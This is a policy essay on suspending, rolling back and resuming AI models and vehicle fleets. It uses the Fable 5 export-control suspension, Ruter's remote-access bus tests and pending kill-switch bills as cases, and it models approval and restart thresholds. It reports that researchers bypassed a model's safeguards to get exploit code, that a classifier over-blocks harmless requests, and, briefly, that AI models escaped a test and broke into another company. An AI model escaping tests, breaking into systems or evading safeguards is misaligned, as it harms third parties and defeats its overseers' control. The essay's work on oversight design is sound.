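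Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, including Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that they were off by midnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

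An order that covered only some users thus stopped the service for everyone. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost it even if their whole staff was American. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for programs that used the models indirectly, and to check their contracts and testing rules before switching to a substitute. Officials need to know whether the company can carry out a partial stop before they order one.

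The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the technique, and over the following two weeks it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. On June 26 the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, but only for users the government had approved. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, almost 19 days after the letter arrived.

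Since the repair, the new classifier has flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and these go to the older Opus 4.8. The company has not said how many more, but even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose Fable handles 10 million programming requests a day, of which 100 use the reported technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of those stops 99. If it also flags an extra 0.5% of harmless requests, about 50,000 legitimate ones go to the weaker model, or roughly 500 for each misuse it prevents. That may be justified if the misuse is dangerous, but not if any free chatbot would have given the same answer.

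### The case for the order and the case against it

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as set out by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to repair the bypass or withdraw the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

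Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and argued that this kind of letter did not require such a review.

Another argument for acting fast is that only Fable's safeguards separated the public from Mythos's much stronger hacking abilities. When someone finds a gap in the safeguards of a model that has been out for three days, nobody can be sure how far the gap extends. A short stop while experts find out may do little harm compared with the worst outcome.

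Anthropic replied that the gap was narrow. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could find without any bypass. It later tested the exploit code, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, removing Fable took very little capability away from attackers. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

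Those tests came from a company that was losing business every day, but government testers could easily repeat them. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That weakens the case for a complete stop, although a strong set of safeguards can still have a serious flaw. The company's first account, on June 12, was also incomplete. It mentioned the weaknesses the model had found but not the exploit code, which the company mentioned in its June 30 account.

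Most outside critics objected to how the government had acted rather than to the power itself. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who complained that the order was not based on a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and warned that private, one-off directives leave the public unaware of the real threat. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal basis plausible but pointed out that controls on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

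The legal basis looked weaker once Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. It also argues that using a hosted model may not count as an export, since the user receives an answer, not the weights. A customer made a similar argument in a lawsuit on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the question unsettled.

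Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some observers therefore suspected a punishment. The dispute does not prove that motive, but a published standard applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to test.

Nobody had told Anthropic in advance what it would have to show to get its models back. The Commerce Department stopped the models, housed the government's testers and decided when to lift the order, so no independent body judged whether the repair was good enough. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision to lift it by citing Anthropic's promise to "proactively detect and address security risks" (Financial Times, cited by Engadget), which sets no measurable condition.

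Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A shared scale would help officials explain orders and companies predict them. But the companies drafting it would also face those orders, so a regulator should set the score at which a model must stop.

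### Remote access to buses

The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter studied the problem as a customer whose supplier could access its vehicles remotely. In 2025 it had experts take two electric buses into a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL.

The Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates, unlike the VDL bus. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had access, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system controlling the battery and power supply. In theory, then, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. Fortune (2025) reports that Yutong could not drive the bus remotely, and that Ruter's fleet included more than 100 Yutong buses.

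Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company as saying that its communication unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or brakes, and that it updates only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, with the operator's approval. This conflicts with Ruter's finding about the power supply. Ruter examined a bus, which is better evidence than a maker's general assurance, but it found only that interference was possible and did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access.

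A promise to ask for approval is also weaker than a barrier that makes approval necessary. Ruter found that the Yutong bus had only one channel between its critical systems and the outside world, so the bus was easy to disconnect. Ruter could also delay updates and inspect them before the bus received them. According to Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, it had introduced such monitoring and delays by June 2026 and planned to test more vehicles that year. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more tightly connected.

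The country where a bus is made matters less than this design might suggest. Sustainable Bus reports that other modern buses, including a Mercedes model, also accept remote updates. Any maker that can send an update to every bus can disable them all by mistake, and a criminal who breaks into its systems can use the same access to disable them.

A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars the sale of passenger vehicles whose automated driving or external communication software comes from companies with close enough ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule does not cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it would not have barred the sale of a city bus like Ruter's.

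Such a ban protects drivers who could never inspect an update themselves, and a foreign government cannot order a supplier to misuse access the supplier does not have. But the ban gives nobody the power to check or delay updates from the remaining suppliers, and it can complicate repairs. The rule lets carmakers keep software written before March 17, 2026, provided no excluded company changes it afterwards. If an excluded company wrote that software, someone else has to fix any faults found later.

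### Committees and emergency officials

Waymo divides some decisions between two internal bodies. In the school bus case, its Field Safety Committee ordered the urgent repair, and 33 days later its Safety Board decided to file a recall. This division lets engineers repair the cars without waiting for a legal decision. But the legal deadline for reporting a defect runs from the company's own decision, so the date of an internal meeting can determine when the public finds out.

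Both bodies belong to Waymo. They can stop a single engineer from releasing a bad update, but they share the company's interest in keeping its cars on the road. Outsiders who wanted a pause near Austin's schools could only ask for one, and Waymo refused.

California gives emergency officials a limited power over driverless fleets. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose duties for driverless cars began in July 2026, an official can send a company a message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

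An order to keep self-driving cars off a street is an operating restriction, and a fire officer is well suited to give it. The officer does not have to understand the driving software to know that cars should stay away. The order covers a small area, and a mistaken one does limited harm. Someone could still impersonate an official, so the company needs to be able to confirm the sender within seconds. Cars already inside the area may get in the way as they leave, and parking at the kerb would sometimes be safer. The officer at the scene is the best person to decide whether they should leave or park.

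### Bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, several proposals in Congress would give the federal government clearer power to stop AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A fourth, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals mainly with emergencies.

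| Proposal | Who would check models | What the government could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, issue emergency orders to halt | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release | Approval could become a bottleneck |
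| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers, which must keep a working shutdown | Order a slowdown, suspension or shutdown | Another agency would still have to decide which models it covers |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would also let CAISI require companies to keep growth in their models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain meaningful human oversight. It is the only one of the first three with a Republican backer. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but if the bill became law in January 2027, most of the rest would have no effect until July 2028.

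Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act in July, after the Fable order and an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. The secretary of homeland security would give the order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company without a working shutdown could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and a company that ignored an order could face up to $20 million a day (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

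*Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which had the most detailed emergency procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Catastrophic here means a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would need a new finding. The company would get a fast hearing at which the government would have to prove its case, and the government would have to lift the order once the risk had passed.

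Under that procedure, Commerce would have had to explain in writing how the Fable bypass could lead to a catastrophe. The same version had serious gaps. Only the verification organisations working with about five of the largest developers had to refer a danger to the government. The office receiving incident reports had no budget and no power to demand documents. The version also made Commerce the only part of the government allowed to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk, which would clash with the Kill Switch Act's powers for Homeland Security. Congress would have to choose one department to prevent the two from giving a company conflicting orders during an emergency.

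In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on any of the AI bills before it. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

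These proposals focus on sending and stopping. The summary of the Kill Switch Act, for instance, lists throttling, suspension and shutdown but not a return to an earlier version. A hospital that depends on a model would be safer if the law also required the developer to keep a tested earlier version or another substitute ready.

### Several people to send, one to stop

A fleet's operator can require several people to approve an update, as key thresholds require several signatures, but allow any one of them to halt it. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of bad updates. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.8% of them (0.2³). But if a tenth of bad updates have faults that don't show up in the test results they all rely on, all three will miss at least 10%. Approvers should therefore look at different evidence. One might review the code, another the canary's results, and a third,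 from outside the engineering team, a sample of real conversations or drives.

Letting anyone stop the fleet leads to more mistaken stops. If 50 employees have the power and each has a 1% chance of using it wrongly in a year, there is about a 40% chance of at least one mistaken stop (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). That risk is acceptable for a chatbot that can resume in minutes, but much worse for thousands of cars carrying passengers or a system that helps run a hospital.

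The operator can reduce the danger by defining "stop" differently for each kind of fleet. For robotaxis, it could mean that cars finish their trips and accept no new ones. For the hospital, it could mean an automatic switch to the substitute. One person could stop the cars in a single city, but a second would have to confirm before the order reached every city. An attacker who stole one employee's password could then disable only part of the fleet. This would slow the response to a fault that is dangerous everywhere, so the second person must always be on call.

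Reversing an update can need fewer approvals than sending one if the operator has prepared for it. Reviewers can keep a short list of recently tested earlier versions, and one engineer on duty can return the fleet to any of them. The reviewers have to remove a version from the list as soon as someone finds a security hole in it.

### A higher bar for starting again

People often say that a company should need stronger evidence to reinstate a version than to stop it, but a day of harm matters equally before and after a stop, so the reason must be something else. Suppose a dangerous version would do as much harm each day as 100 minor accidents, and a day without the version would harm users as much as five. Stopping it is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 5%, and the same threshold applies when deciding whether to restart it.

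Suppose a credible report puts that chance at 10%. The operator should stop without waiting for proof. It then checks a repaired version with a test that passes all safe versions but also 30% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such cases, all 900 safe versions pass, and so do 30 of the 100 dangerous ones. A version that passes therefore has a 3.2% chance of being dangerous (30/930), so the service can resume.

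If the company designs an easier test that passes 60% of dangerous versions, a version that passes still has a 6.3% chance (60/960) of being dangerous, and the service should stay off. A report is therefore enough reason to stop a fleet, but restarting it should require a demanding test. Someone outside the company should approve that test, because the company wants to resume service.

A strict standard for resuming a fleet doesn't work if nobody can meet it or nobody has written it down. In this example, each unnecessary day of waiting after a good test harms users as much as five accidents would, but prevents an average of 3.2. Whoever stops a fleet should announce within a few days what evidence would allow it to resume. They can change the conditions if they learn something new, but they should explain why.

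### Emergency orders that expire

An expiry date ends an emergency order even if officials have lost interest or do not want to admit a mistake. The time limit must be short to be of much use. Commerce lifted the Fable controls after 18 days, so the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit would have changed nothing. Written reasons on the first day and a hearing within the first week would have helped much more, because the two sides disagreed about facts that testers could check quickly.

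A time limit can also be too short. If an order lapses while engineers are still looking for the cause, the company could wait it out and switch the dangerous version back on. Officials should be able to renew an order, but only with new evidence or proof that the old danger remains. An independent judge or panel should decide whether to renew it, since the officials who gave the order will be inclined to defend it. Reviewers may need to hear secret evidence in private, but the public should at least learn what kind of danger the order addresses and when the order ends.

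### A right to refuse or delay

Ruter's barrier gives an operator time to examine an update. Business customers of hosted models get similar time when they stay on a fixed snapshot. A delay helps most when other operators install the update first, because their problems serve as a warning. If every operator waits for the others, none of them gets that warning, so the developer still needs volunteers for its canary release.

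Delays are dangerous when an update closes a security hole. Attackers can compare the old and new software to find out what changed, then use the hole against everyone who has not installed the repair. A contract could let the operator delay new features for up to 30 days and urgent security repairs for up to two. An operator that refuses a safety repair should have to take the affected vehicles out of service, unless it can show that the repair is unsafe. The developer should also have to tell the operator what an update changes, because otherwise a bus company can postpone the update but has little basis for judging it.

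### Outside confirmation before service resumes

An outside assessor can prevent a company from declaring its own repair a success, but only if one is available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about checks before release, which bind companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to carry them out. It adds that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing.

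Suppose five developers each release a major version every six weeks, or about 43 releases a year in total, and each check takes one team three weeks. A team can complete about 17 checks a year, so just three teams could keep up with normal releases, with room for only about eight more checks a year. If a withdrawn model had to join the end of the queue, a safe repair could wait for weeks, so at least one team should keep time free for emergencies.

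A quick assessor can still be wrong, and its approval may make everyone else less careful. Resuming the service in stages, as after any other update, is safer. The assessor would approve the first 1% and see the results before the next step. The developer, the operator and the regulator would each keep the power to stop the service again.
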